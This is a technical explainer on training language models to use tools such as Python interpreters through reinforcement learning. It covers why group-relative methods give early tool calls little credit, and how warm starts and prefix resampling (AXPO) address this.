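# Tool-integrated reasoning in language models, and why it is hard to learn when to call a tool

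## What tool-integrated reasoning is and how models are trained to do it

In tool-integrated reasoning, a language model solves a problem by alternating between writing text and calling an external program, whose output it uses as it continues. The program is often a Python interpreter, and sometimes a search engine or a routine that enlarges part of an image. A language model by itself generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and easily makes mistakes in long exact calculations. A program can do these calculations exactly but cannot interpret a question. Developers now teach models to combine the two largely through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts. This training often goes wrong. Some models never develop the habit of calling a tool, some lose it, and others call one for nearly everything.

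Suppose a user asks a model how many whole numbers n from 1 to 10,000 make n² + 1 a prime number. The model writes a sentence or two of reasoning, to the effect that each case needs testing, and then a short program:

```python
from sympy import isprime
print(sum(isprime(n*n + 1) for n in range(1, 10001)))
```

An interpreter runs the program and returns 841, which the model gives as its answer. The answer is correct and matches the count Lagneau (2012) lists in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

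The task is tedious to do in text alone. Every odd n above 1 makes n² + 1 even, but that still leaves 5,000 even values of n to test, the largest giving 100,000,001, and a single mistake can make the count wrong. A model could instead recall the formula that the mathematicians Hardy and Littlewood conjectured for the number of such primes. According to OEIS entry *A331942*, the formula predicts 855, which is less than 2% too high, but a checker that requires the exact number marks it wrong.

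### The loop

The model itself runs nothing. It writes a tool call, a piece of output in a fixed format that makes an outside program run, and the surrounding software does the rest. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL* (short for tool-integrated reinforcement learning), put the cycle into three lines:

$$(r_k, c_k) = M(Q \oplus s_{k-1})$$
$$o_k = I(c_k)$$
$$s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus r_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k$$

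Here Q is the question, M the model, I the interpreter and s the transcript so far; ⊕ joins text end to end. In round k, the model reads the question and the transcript, then writes reasoning r and code c. The interpreter runs the code and returns an output o, and r, c and o are added to the end of the transcript. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of more code. The prime-counting example needs one round.

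The software monitors the model's output for a marker that closes a code block. When the marker appears, it pauses the model, runs the latest block in a sandbox (an isolated environment where a crash can't stop the training run), adds the result to the transcript and lets the model continue. Error messages go back to the model too, but Li and colleagues include only the last line of each because the full message is long and mostly file paths. In one of their examples, the model tried to evaluate a polynomial, got the error that an integer "is not subscriptable", rewrote the faulty function and reached the right answer.

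Pausing for tool calls slows training. In Li and colleagues' setup, a training step took 118 seconds on average with no tool, 237 with one permitted call per attempt, and 288 with two. They therefore capped the number of calls. Past the cap, the software doesn't run any more code and the model has to finish in plain text. Raising the cap from one call to two improved the average accuracy of their 1.5-billion-parameter model by about two percentage points.

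Such a transcript contains text that the model did not write. Training adjusts the model to lower a loss, a number that falls as the model gives the tokens of the training text a higher probability. If the loss covered the interpreter's "841", training would teach the model to produce a program's output without running it, which is the guesswork the tool is meant to replace. Developers therefore mask the output, which means that its tokens stay in the transcript for the model to read but do not count towards the loss. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ToRA*, already computed their loss only on the reasoning and the programs. Li and colleagues report that masking made reinforcement learning much more stable, which they attribute to the model no longer trying to memorize particular outputs. Masking also makes sense because reinforcement learning assigns credit and blame for choices, and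 the model did not choose those tokens. The second "841", in the final answer, stays in the loss because the model wrote it, so the model can still learn to carry a result over correctly.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

Contest mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a short rule can check the model's final answer against the known one, without anyone grading the steps in between. The resulting score, called an answer reward, depends only on whether the final answer is correct. In *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, while Li and colleagues give 1 and −1.

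Most of the work on tool use that follows relies on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. The method starts by having the current model attempt the same question several times. Each complete attempt, tool calls included, is a rollout, and the rollouts for one question form a group: 64 of them in the original work, 16 in Li and colleagues' experiments. The model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ, and usually some succeed and some fail. The method scores each rollout and then computes its advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than its group:

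$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Take a group of eight with four correct answers and rewards of 1 and 0. The mean is 0.5, every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well, and the correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation gets ±0.94.) Rewards of 1 and −1 lead to the same advantages, since the standardizing removes the scale. In general, if a fraction p of the group is correct, a correct rollout gets √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1−p)). A rare success therefore counts for a lot:

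| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

In the top and bottom rows, all eight rewards are equal, so the formula gives 0/0. *AgentMath* (2025) shows the usual fix, adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. The model therefore learns nothing from such a group. The method treats a near miss the same as a hopeless attempt when all eight fail, and it favors none of the attempts when all eight succeed.

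The advantage then changes the model. Every token of a rollout receives the rollout's advantage. If it is positive, the update makes those tokens more likely in that context; if it is negative, less likely. A limit keeps each step small. For each token the method takes the ratio ρ between its new and its old probability and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

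With the common setting ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a successful rollout by more than a fifth brings no further gain. GRPO is crude because it reinforces a pointless remark in a correct solution as much as the decisive line, and these errors average out only over many groups. It is attractive because it takes less compute than the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which usually trains a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO uses the group average instead.

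*DAPO* (2025), a widely used revision of GRPO by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong with newly sampled ones. It raises the upper limit on ρ from 1.2 to 1.28 so that the probability of unlikely tokens can rise faster. It also weights the loss by token instead of by rollout and penalizes overlong answers more as they get longer. Together, these changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 30% to 50% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest whose answers are all whole numbers.

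### From copied examples to reinforcement learning

Early on, developers described the tool in the prompt without changing the model. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces the shift from prompting to supervised training on examples, and then to training on rewards.

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model make its own training examples. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, a handful of demonstrations for each of five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. The model then inserted candidate calls into ordinary web text. The researchers ran the calls, kept only those whose results made the following words noticeably easier to predict, and trained the model on the text with these calls included. On three sets of arithmetic word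 problems, the trained model scored 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0% with calls enabled, compared with 14.8%, 6.3% and 15.0% with calls switched off. But the filtering was wasteful, and more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

Gou and colleagues trained open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4. They had GPT-4 solve problems from two mathematics training sets by alternating reasoning with programs, and kept about 16,000 transcripts with correct answers as training data. Because these transcripts mostly showed only one way to solve each problem, they added the models' own successful attempts in a further round of training, along with failed attempts that a 34-billion-parameter model had corrected. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 34-billion-parameter coding version scored 50.8%, while GPT-4 scored 42.5% in text alone and 51.8% when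 it wrote programs. Without the reasoning text, the 7-billion-parameter version's score fell from 44.6% to 36.8%.

A model that learns by imitation tends to call tools the way its examples do. In ToRL, Li and colleagues skipped imitation and trained Qwen2.5-Math base models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters directly with GRPO. They used 28,740 competition questions, allowed one tool call per rollout, and rewarded only the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 14 points above the same training without a tool. That lead is only about four problems, because the exam has 30 and the model answered each once, but the model also led on the four other test sets they tried. The share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 steps. A model that seldom writes code starts from a much worse position than these mathematics models did.

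Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReTool*, which first circulated in 2025, kept a supervised stage as a warm start, meaning training on example transcripts before the reinforcement learning begins. To make the examples, they had a language model rewrite existing text solutions, with code and its output in place of the hand calculations. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with PPO and rewards of 1 and −1. Their comparisons on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 runs, separate the ingredients unusually well:

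| Version of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 26.7% |
| Warm start only, with the interpreter | 40.9% |
| Reinforcement learning in text only, 1,080 steps | 40.0% |
| Warm start, then reinforcement learning with the interpreter, 400 steps | 67.0% |

Neither the examples nor text-only reinforcement learning performs nearly as well as the full recipe. By the end of reinforcement learning, nearly 98% of responses contained code, and the average response was about 40% shorter than at the start. The scores in all four projects reflect the open models of their time, which had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The developers of the largest commercial systems publish much less about how they train tool use.

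### Three separate skills

Calling a tool well takes three abilities: writing a valid call, deciding when to call, and using the result. Training can build or damage each of them separately.

Writing a valid call means producing code that runs, or a search request in the right format. Reinforcement learning improves this skill without rewarding it directly. In Li and colleagues' runs, the share of code that ran without errors rose throughout training, although the reward depended only on the answer. Adding a half-point penalty for code that failed to run did not raise accuracy. They suspect that the penalty favored very simple programs, which rarely crash but also rarely solve hard problems.

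Deciding when to call a tool is a separate problem, as Toolformer shows. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, the trained model called a tool for only 8.5% of questions when it wrote the most probable token at each step, and it scored 19.3%. Schick and colleagues then made it start a call whenever the token that opens one ranked among its ten most probable. It called a tool for every question, and its score rose to 26.3%. So the model could already write useful calls and use the results, but it rarely started one. Some of its decisions not to call a tool were sound, however. On another set of factual questions, it did better than average on the ones it chose to answer without a tool.

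Timing also matters within a single solution. Most systems run every code block as soon as it is complete, even one that only defines a function. Wang and colleagues examined 768 responses from an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way and found that unexpected returns from code execution interrupted 4.98% of them, leading to invented outputs and wrong answers. When they let the model write code first and request execution later, the figure fell to 0.68%.

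Using the result involves reading the output correctly, repairing code after an error message, and noticing when a number contradicts earlier reasoning. A program can run without errors and still compute something slightly different from what was asked. If the prime-counting program had stopped at 9,999, an easy slip in Python, it would still have printed 841, but only because the case it skipped, 10,000² + 1, equals 17 × 5,882,353 and so is not prime. Some methods don't teach all of this skill. Schick and colleagues generated each call independently, so their training text contained no examples of one tool's output being used as another's input, and the model could not learn to chain tools.

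An answer reward gives a single score for deciding when to call a tool, writing the program, and interpreting its output. If a model writes a sound program at the right moment but then misreads the output, GRPO assigns the program's tokens the same negative advantage as the tokens containing the misreading.

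## Why tool calls get little learning signal early in training

Suppose that, on a given question, a model calls a tool with probability q. It answers correctly with probability p_tool when it calls and with probability p_text when it works in text alone. With an answer reward of 1 or 0, its average reward is

$$A = q\,p_{\text{tool}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{text}}$$

Training makes rollouts that score above the average more likely and the others less likely. Rollouts with a call differ from the average by p_tool − A, which simplifies to (1−q)(p_tool − p_text), and they make up a share q of what the model samples. Multiplying the two gives the push on the tendency to call:

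$$q(1-q)(p_{\text{tool}} - p_{\text{text}})$$

*PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that the tool-use rate (the share of rollouts with at least one tool call) changes at exactly this speed in an idealized training process. In that process, each rollout's probability grows or shrinks at a relative rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the update within a group but not its direction.

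The direction of the push depends only on whether p_tool exceeds p_text. Training therefore discourages a tool that leads to the right answer half the time if the model solves the same question in text 60% of the time. This is a problem early in training, because a new model has usually had far more practice at reasoning in text than at writing calls. If q = 0.27, p_tool = 0.3 and p_text = 0.5, the average reward is 0.446, rollouts with a call average 0.146 less, and the push is −0.039. If p_tool were 0.7, the push would be +0.039. But the model gets better at calling only in rollouts where it calls, and the negative push makes those rarer.

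In the idealized equations, such a handicap can persist throughout training. Both p_tool and p_text rise, because correct rollouts of either kind gain probability, but whichever started higher stays higher. In the example, the tool-use rate would settle at 18%, the share of initially correct rollouts that contained a call (0.081 out of 0.446). In real training, p_tool can overtake p_text, because a model that learns to write valid calls on one question also writes them better on others. Hu and colleagues' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model roughly fit the condition. After a warm start on examples with one call each, access to tools made almost no difference to accuracy, and GRPO raised the tool-use rate to about 75%. After a warm start on examples with four or more calls, access to tools lowered accuracy by 20 points, and the same GRPO training reduced the tool-use rate to below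 10%.

The factor q(1−q) matters when calls are rare. Even if calling pays by a steady margin, the equations take nearly four times as long to bring the tool-use rate from 2% to 50% as from 27% to 50%. They also assume that training sees every possible rollout in proportion to its probability. GRPO sees only a handful per question, and in a group of eight a rare behavior often doesn't occur at all:

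| Tool-use rate q | q(1−q) | Groups of eight with no tool call | Groups of eight with at least one correct tool-using rollout, if p_tool = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.4% | 73% |
| 27% | 0.20 | 8% | 49% |
| 2% | 0.02 | 85% | 5% |

The model cannot learn to call a tool from a group that contains no tool calls. The percentages assume that q is the same for every question. In practice q varies between questions, so even more groups contain no call than the table shows.

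### Calls that fail together

In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) tracked tool use while training the 2, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3-VL-Thinking, Alibaba's family of open models that read images and text. The models could use a Python interpreter, web search and a tool that enlarges part of an image, or answer without tools. The researchers first trained the models on about 64,000 correct transcripts, then used GRPO on about 37,000 questions, with eight rollouts per question and an answer reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not.

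At the first step of reinforcement learning, about 27% of rollouts contained a tool call, and the rate stayed between 20% and 35% for the rest of the run. Some questions had at least one tool call among their eight rollouts. On about 40% of these questions, every rollout with a call was wrong, while on about 25%, every rollout without a call was wrong.

If all the tool-using rollouts in a group fail, their call tokens cannot get a positive advantage. Here are some possible results for a group in which two of the eight rollouts called a tool:

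| Correct among the 2 with a call | Correct among the 6 without | Advantages of the two rollouts with a call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 | 3 | −0.77 and −0.77 |
| 0 | 6 | −1.73 and −1.73 |
| 1 | 0 | +2.65 and −0.38 |
| 1 | 3 | +1 and −1 |

If some text-only rollouts succeed, training makes the calls less likely. If no rollout succeeds, training doesn't change how likely they are, even though a better call might have solved the question. *ToolVision* (2026) calls this a blind spot, since some questions in all-wrong groups become solvable with tools. Groups with equal rewards can be common. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, trained a model to use a calculator for Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. In their run with DAPO, which discards such groups, 60.7% of the groups were all right or all wrong.

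The 40% and 25% that Kang and colleagues report are weaker evidence about the quality of the calls than they appear. At a tool-use rate of 27%, a group of eight contains on average about two rollouts with a call and six without, and two attempts are much more likely to all fail than six. If every rollout succeeded half the time, with or without a tool, two would both fail in 25% of groups and six would all fail in under 2%. So the difference doesn't show that p_tool was below p_text. The steady tool-use rate also suggests that the two were roughly equal, or that calls helped on some questions and not on others, because a clear disadvantage on all questions should have lowered the rate. Still, on about four in ten of the questions where the model tried a tool, GRPO had no successful call to reinforce.

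Kang and colleagues blame the low rate on what they call the thinking-acting gap: developers train reasoning models heavily to think and much less to act. The examples in the warm start may be a simpler explanation. Only about 25% of them contained a tool call, close to the 27% at the first step. The model that wrote them was Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, and the smaller models seem to have picked up its habits. These are the tool-use rates on two sets of mathematics problems with diagrams:

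| | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B (wrote the examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaMath, untrained | 86.4% | 17.0% | 50.7% | 36.5% |
| DynaMath, after the warm start | 34.3% | 38.9% | 34.1% | |
| Math-VR, untrained | 76.7% | 1.6% | 22.5% | 15.1% |
| Math-VR, after the warm start | 8.0% | 10.6% | 9.8% | |

Three models whose rates began far apart ended up close together and not far from the 32B model's. GRPO then moved the 8B model's rates only slightly, to 30.7% and 7.6%. Kang and colleagues didn't vary the share of examples with calls, so it's unclear how much of their models' low rate came from those examples. Early training can change how often a model calls tools. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained only for accuracy stayed near one call per question, while one first trained with rewards for tool use made three to five.

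### Keeping the reasoning and resampling the call

Kang and colleagues propose AXPO (Agent eXplorative Policy Optimization), which tries to find a successful tool call when the ordinary group of rollouts contains none. It builds on the observation that a failed rollout may have reasoned well up to the call. For example, a model can correctly decide to enlarge a sign in a photograph but then give the wrong coordinates. Starting again from the question would use most of the computation to redo the part that worked, and most of the new rollouts would contain no call anyway.

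The approach only makes sense if the same reasoning can lead to different calls. To check this, the researchers took failed rollouts, kept the model's reasoning up to its first call, and had the model write the rest 16 times. A language model then sorted the 16 calls by purpose. On average they fell into about three kinds (2.9 to 3.4, depending on the tool), although in about 30% of cases all 16 were of one kind.

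AXPO first samples eight rollouts per question, as GRPO does. It then selects the questions for which some rollouts called a tool and all of those were wrong, even if a text-only rollout succeeded. It cuts a failed tool-calling rollout just after the marker that opens the call and keeps the text up to that point as a prefix. The model writes four new continuations from this prefix, each with its own tool call and final answer. AXPO limits these extra continuations to 25% of the ordinary number of rollouts. No question gets a second resampled prefix until each has had one, and AXPO starts with the rollouts whose call tokens had the lowest average probability, since the model was least sure of those.

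Proposition 1 in Kang and colleagues' work compares N such continuations with N fresh rollouts. A fresh rollout is both tool-using and correct with probability q·p_tool. A continuation always contains a call, so it only has to be correct, which happens with some probability p_prefix. If p_prefix is at least q·p_tool, then

$$1-(1-p_{\text{prefix}})^N \;\ge\; 1-(1-q\,p_{\text{tool}})^N$$

Each side of the condition is the chance of getting at least one correct tool-using rollout. With q = 0.27, p_tool = 0.3 and N = 8, fresh sampling produces one 49% of the time. Eight continuations of a prefix that succeeds at the average rate, 0.3, produce one 94% of the time. The condition is easy to meet, because a prefix that succeeds only 8.1% of the time does as well as fresh sampling.

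However, AXPO resamples prefixes that are less likely than average to succeed, because it selects questions on which every tool-using rollout has just failed. Four continuations of an average prefix would produce at least one success 76% of the time, but during training, resampling produced a success in only about 12% of these cases. Fresh sampling would presumably also do badly on those questions, so the inequality may well hold there too, but the practical advantage is much smaller than in the example.

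AXPO computes advantages separately for the new continuations and the prefix they share. If the continuations simply joined the original group, the same prefix would appear in both a failed and a successful rollout, and the update would push the probabilities of its tokens down and up at once. Instead, the four continuations form their own group, and their advantages apply only to the text after the cut. If one of the four is correct, it gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58. AXPO compares the prefix with the original group, giving it a reward of 1 if any continuation succeeded and 0 otherwise, and recomputes the group's advantages. Suppose two of the eight original rollouts were correct, both without a tool. The failed tool-using rollout had an advantage of −0.58. If one continuation succeeds, the group has three successes, and the prefix, including the marker that opens the call, gets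 +1.29 instead. The update leaves out the original failed call.

This rule favors calling a tool. A text-only rollout has one chance to earn the reward, whereas a resampled prefix earns it if any of four continuations succeeds. If each continuation is right only 10% of the time, the prefix still gets credit 34% of the time. Training can therefore reinforce tool calls on questions the model would answer better in text. This may partly explain why the tool-use rate rose by 28 points during training with AXPO. After AXPO, the 4B model called a tool in 96.2% of its DynaMath attempts, compared with 27.7% after GRPO, but its accuracy was no higher (76.4% against 77.2%).

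Overall accuracy did go up. The table shows the average over nine benchmarks of visual mathematics, fine detail in images, and search:

| Model size | GRPO, single attempt | AXPO, single attempt | GRPO, any of four attempts | AXPO, any of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 50.7% | 51.8% | 66.8% | 69.6% |
| 4B | 58.8% | 60.2% | 71.7% | 74.1% |
| 8B | 60.5% | 62.3% | 74.0% | 75.8% |

The untrained 32B model scored 62.9% and 75.1%, so the 8B model trained with AXPO nearly matches it on one attempt and slightly exceeds it on four. The gains are largest on questions that depend on small visual details. At 8B, they average 2.9 points on the image-detail benchmarks and 0.6 on mathematics. In one of the image questions, the model must find the number to the left of 1000 in a Hong Kong street scene, where a sign reads "Tel: 2563 1000". The model trained with GRPO repeatedly considered enlarging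 the image but never did, and answered 999. The one trained with AXPO enlarged the sign and answered 2563.

To test whether the improvement comes just from extra sampling, the researchers compared methods at 8B on four of the benchmarks. GRPO scored 51.9%, and 52.4% with twice as many rollouts. AXPO scored 53.9% with at most 25% more rollouts than standard GRPO. When the researchers used the extra rollouts on the same questions but started each one from scratch, the score was 52.1%, which supports the idea that the gain comes from keeping the prefix. Giving extra reward for calling a tool lowered GRPO's score to 50.8%, and deducting reward for each call lowered it to 46.0%.

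These differences are small. Several versions of AXPO with one part removed scored below plain GRPO, including one that chose prefixes at random (51.0%) and one that added the continuations to the original group (51.2%). Either the method works only as a whole, or scores move by a point or so for other reasons. Kang and colleagues repeated each evaluation four times, and scores on a single benchmark typically varied by a little over a point, but this doesn't measure how much results would differ between training runs. They trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and they expect that all-wrong groups may be less common in models with 32 billion or more.

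### Broken calls, long rollouts and later mistakes

When the final answer is wrong, a call that almost worked, such as a program with a missing bracket, gets no more reward than a useless one. *MENTOR* (Choi, Song et al., 2025) compared Qwen3-8B with the much larger Qwen3-235B on the same problems. The 8B model called tools more often but solved fewer problems. It tended to call simple or redundant functions, and its calls often failed to run. When trained with a reward based only on the final answer, it learned to avoid tools, as the formula predicts for a model whose calls mostly fail.

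Model size probably helps. In Kang and colleagues' tests before any training, access to tools lowered the 2B model's average score from 36.9% to 35.6% and raised the 32B model's from 56.2% to 62.9%. A larger model may therefore start with p_tool already above p_text and need no special help to begin calling tools.

Bad tool calls can also earn full reward. In *IAPO*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to use six image-editing tools on charts and tables, three for marking or masking columns and three for rows. They tested it on 256 charts where either the column tools or the row tools were clearly right. Early in GRPO training, nearly half of its calls used the wrong kind, about the same as choosing at random. After 100 steps it still misused a tool 30 times, compared with 4 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way. The researchers attribute this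 to the smaller model often working out the answer despite a bad edit, so that the rollout earned full reward and GRPO reinforced the wrong call along with the rest.

Good and bad calls are hard to tell apart partly because a call is a small piece of a rollout. The decision to make one can come down to a single marker token, and the call itself may be 40 tokens in a rollout of 2,000. Since GRPO gives all of these tokens the same advantage, a single reward provides little information about the call. The original GRPO also averages over the tokens of each rollout, so each call token counts for less as the rollout gets longer. The shared advantage hides differences between calls. *TRACE* (2026), a study of search agents, shows that one call may find the decisive evidence, another may add nothing, and a third may lead the model to abandon an answer it already had. Calls are also hard to judge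 because a wrong early one may only become visible many turns later, according to *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter agent. The agent's developers therefore also rank failed rollouts by how close they came to success.

GRPO also penalizes a good tool call when the model makes a mistake later, such as misreading the output of a correct program. *TAPO* (2026) proposes correcting this by finding matching calls in successful rollouts from the same batch and using them to cancel part of the penalty. Other developers use a separate reward model to grade each call.

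*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) proves that such errors need not cancel out, even when most rollouts with calls succeed. The proof covers a version of GRPO that counts each rollout once per turn (one stretch of model output between tool results) when computing the group's mean and standard deviation. In a group with both correct and wrong rollouts, the sum of the advantages over all call tokens is negative exactly when the wrong rollouts contain more call tokens per turn than the correct ones.

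Suppose that five of eight rollouts are correct, each with one 40-token call and a turn for the answer. The other three are wrong, each with three 40-token calls and a turn for the answer. The correct rollouts average 20 call tokens per turn and the wrong ones 30. Every token in a correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.10, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.91. The correct rollouts contain 200 call tokens and the wrong ones 360, so the advantages summed over call tokens come to about 219 − 329 = −110. The update therefore discourages tool calls on balance, even though most of the rollouts were correct and all of them used a tool.

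Wrong rollouts tend to contain more calls because models retry failed ones. In the same work's experiments, models were more likely to call a tool in the next turn after a failed call than after a successful one, and wrong rollouts contained more retries in all four models tested. Retrying after an error is sensible, but if the rollout ends in a wrong answer, each retry increases the penalty by adding tokens with a negative advantage, even if it fixed the original error.

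Averaging the loss over all tokens in a batch, as DAPO does, can make matters worse because it gives long rollouts more weight than short ones, and the long ones often went wrong after several failed calls. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this weighting turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of training batches.

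## Ways to teach tool calling at the start of training

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers tends to discourage tool calls when early ones fail, before the model has learned to make better ones. Developers therefore usually help the model call tools at the start and withdraw the help later. They can give it transcripts to imitate, put worked examples in its prompt, or begin with a training stage that rewards correct tool operations. Some projects skip this help and rely on models and tasks that suit tool use from the start.

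### Warm starts

In a typical warm start, a stronger model solves a few thousand questions with the tools, and the developers keep the transcripts that end in the right answer. They train the smaller model to imitate these transcripts, then stop using them when reinforcement learning begins.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools* (REVPT), first tried to skip this stage. They used reinforcement learning alone to train Qwen2.5-VL, an open family of models that read images and text, to use four image tools, which detect objects, enlarge a region, trace edges and estimate depth. The model used the tools less and less. The researchers suspect this happened because it could solve many of the questions without them, and because processed images such as depth maps looked unlike anything in its earlier training. They then had GPT-4.1 write transcripts, with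 a prompt that encouraged tool use, and trained on about 1,500 of them before starting reinforcement learning on 20,000 questions. *VepAgent* (2026) reports the same decline in a system for predicting events in videos and explains it in much the same way. Neither paper gives figures for the decline.

The warm start taught REVPT's models to use the tools, but this improved the average score of only the smaller one. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 65.7% over eight benchmarks, compared with 60.6% after similar reinforcement learning in text alone. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4% with either kind of training.

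Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MEDVISTAGYM*, measured what happens with and without a warm start. They trained InternVL3 models to answer questions about medical images with 15 tools, including programs that outline organs and a search of drug databases. GPT-5 wrote the example transcripts and graded them for quality. These are the average scores over six test sets:

| Version | 2B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
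| Untrained, no tools | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| Untrained, with tools | 29.4% | 38.9% |
| GRPO in text only | 45.6% | 52.7% |
| GRPO with tools, no warm start | 47.1% | 50.7% |
| Warm start only, with tools | 47.5% | 56.7% |
| Warm start, then GRPO with tools | 51.8% | 63.1% |

Without a warm start, the 8B model ended up below its untrained score without tools. The main text reports 50.74% for this run, but an appendix reports 31.33% and doesn't explain the difference. The appendix also gives much lower scores than the main text for the other partial versions, but the run without a warm start comes last among them in both places.

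More than two thirds of the 12-point gap at 8B comes from one test set, the radiology questions of SLAKE, where the model scored 30% without a warm start and 81% with one. On the other two test sets from the training domains, the warm start changed the score by less than two points either way. On the three sets from outside those domains, it added about eight points on average.

A warm start can be necessary for reinforcement learning to work, even if it barely improves the model's scores by itself. In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code that rotates, flips and crops images. The warm start used about 5,000 example transcripts produced by GPT-5. Some contained a deliberate error, such as a crashing program, followed by a repair, and some needed no tool. On a test that requires several tools in sequence, the model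 scored 18.1% before training, 26.6% after the warm start and 60.1% after reinforcement learning. On V\*, a test of small details in large images, the warm start lowered the score from 74.6% to 71.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 83.7%. Reinforcement learning without the warm start brought no meaningful improvement, even though the model was also rewarded for correct tool operations. The researchers attribute this to the enormous number of programs a model can write, few of which help. The warm start seems to have mattered mainly because it got the model to write some useful programs, which GRPO could then reinforce.

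Imitation also carries more information per example, because the model gets a correction for every token, while in reinforcement learning it gets one number for a whole rollout. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) compares supervised training with reinforcement learning on chemistry tools, using the same reference sequences of calls for both. Supervised training alone matched the reference calls better on all three models tested, by 0.3 to 9.0 points. It also led by 5.5 to 8.5 points in the share of questions solved, but that gap has a simpler cause. The example transcripts ended in complete answers, while the reward in the reinforcement learning runs checked only the calls.

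The advantage of a warm start may depend on the task. In *AdaReasoner* (2026), it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 24.9 points on a spatial planning test and 19.8 on jigsaw puzzles. The paper nevertheless suggests that reinforcement learning alone may suit open-ended tasks better, because examples narrow what the model tries. *AdaTooler-V* (2025), which covers images and videos, calls the supervised stage indispensable and reports lower scores without it. All these comparisons with and without a warm start used models of at most 8 billion parameters. A larger model that already gains from tools may need a warm start less.

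### What the example transcripts pass on

Developers disagree about how to make the transcripts. Splicing code into existing text solutions, as Feng and colleagues did for ReTool, is cheap, but the surrounding reasoning came from a model that never had to decide whether to call a tool or react to what came back. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* argues that such transcripts show how to write a call but not when or why to make one, or what to do after a failure. To get real transcripts, its researchers had a 30-billion-parameter coding model solve problems with a working interpreter and kept 3,000 of the results. They trained two small models on either ReTool's data or their own, then tested them on the AIME before any reinforcement learning:

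| With the interpreter | Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.8% | 5.6% | 17.9% | 16.3% |
| After spliced transcripts | 6.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| After real transcripts | 17.9% | 18.2% | 33.2% | 29.8% |

The spliced transcripts left the 4B model far worse than before. But the two data sets also differ in other ways. The real one includes programming problems, and the researchers selected most of its transcripts with a model that scores quality. Spliced transcripts did work well for Feng and colleagues, whose 32-billion-parameter model gained a lot from the warm start alone. The 4B model that learned from real transcripts later reached about 70% on both exams, but there is no matching run for the model that learned from spliced ones, so it's unclear how much of the early gap reinforcement learning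 would have closed.

A model trained on real transcripts can also pick up the teacher's habits. Kang and colleagues' small models ended up calling tools about as rarely as the model that wrote their examples. In REVPT, the 3-billion-parameter model relied on object detection and depth estimation and seldom enlarged images or traced edges, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the mix of tools in GPT-4.1's transcripts. They had at first offered more tools, such as ones for rotating images and drawing lines, but the model hardly used them.

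The transcripts' other contents also affect performance. Zhou and colleagues added a sentence or two to each example on whether a tool would suit the question and why. After the warm start, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 80.2% on CV-Bench, a test of visual perception, compared with 77.8% when the examples lacked these hints. Keeping the hints but leaving out the ordinary question-answering examples lowered the score to 76.8%.

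Accuracy alone can hide the effects of a warm start. Hu and colleagues warm-started three versions of a model on examples with few, more or many tool calls. After GRPO, the three reached similar accuracy with tools, although their tool-use rates had moved far apart. The version warm-started on few calls per example did about equally well with tools on or off, while the other two still did worse with them on.

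### Worked examples in the prompt

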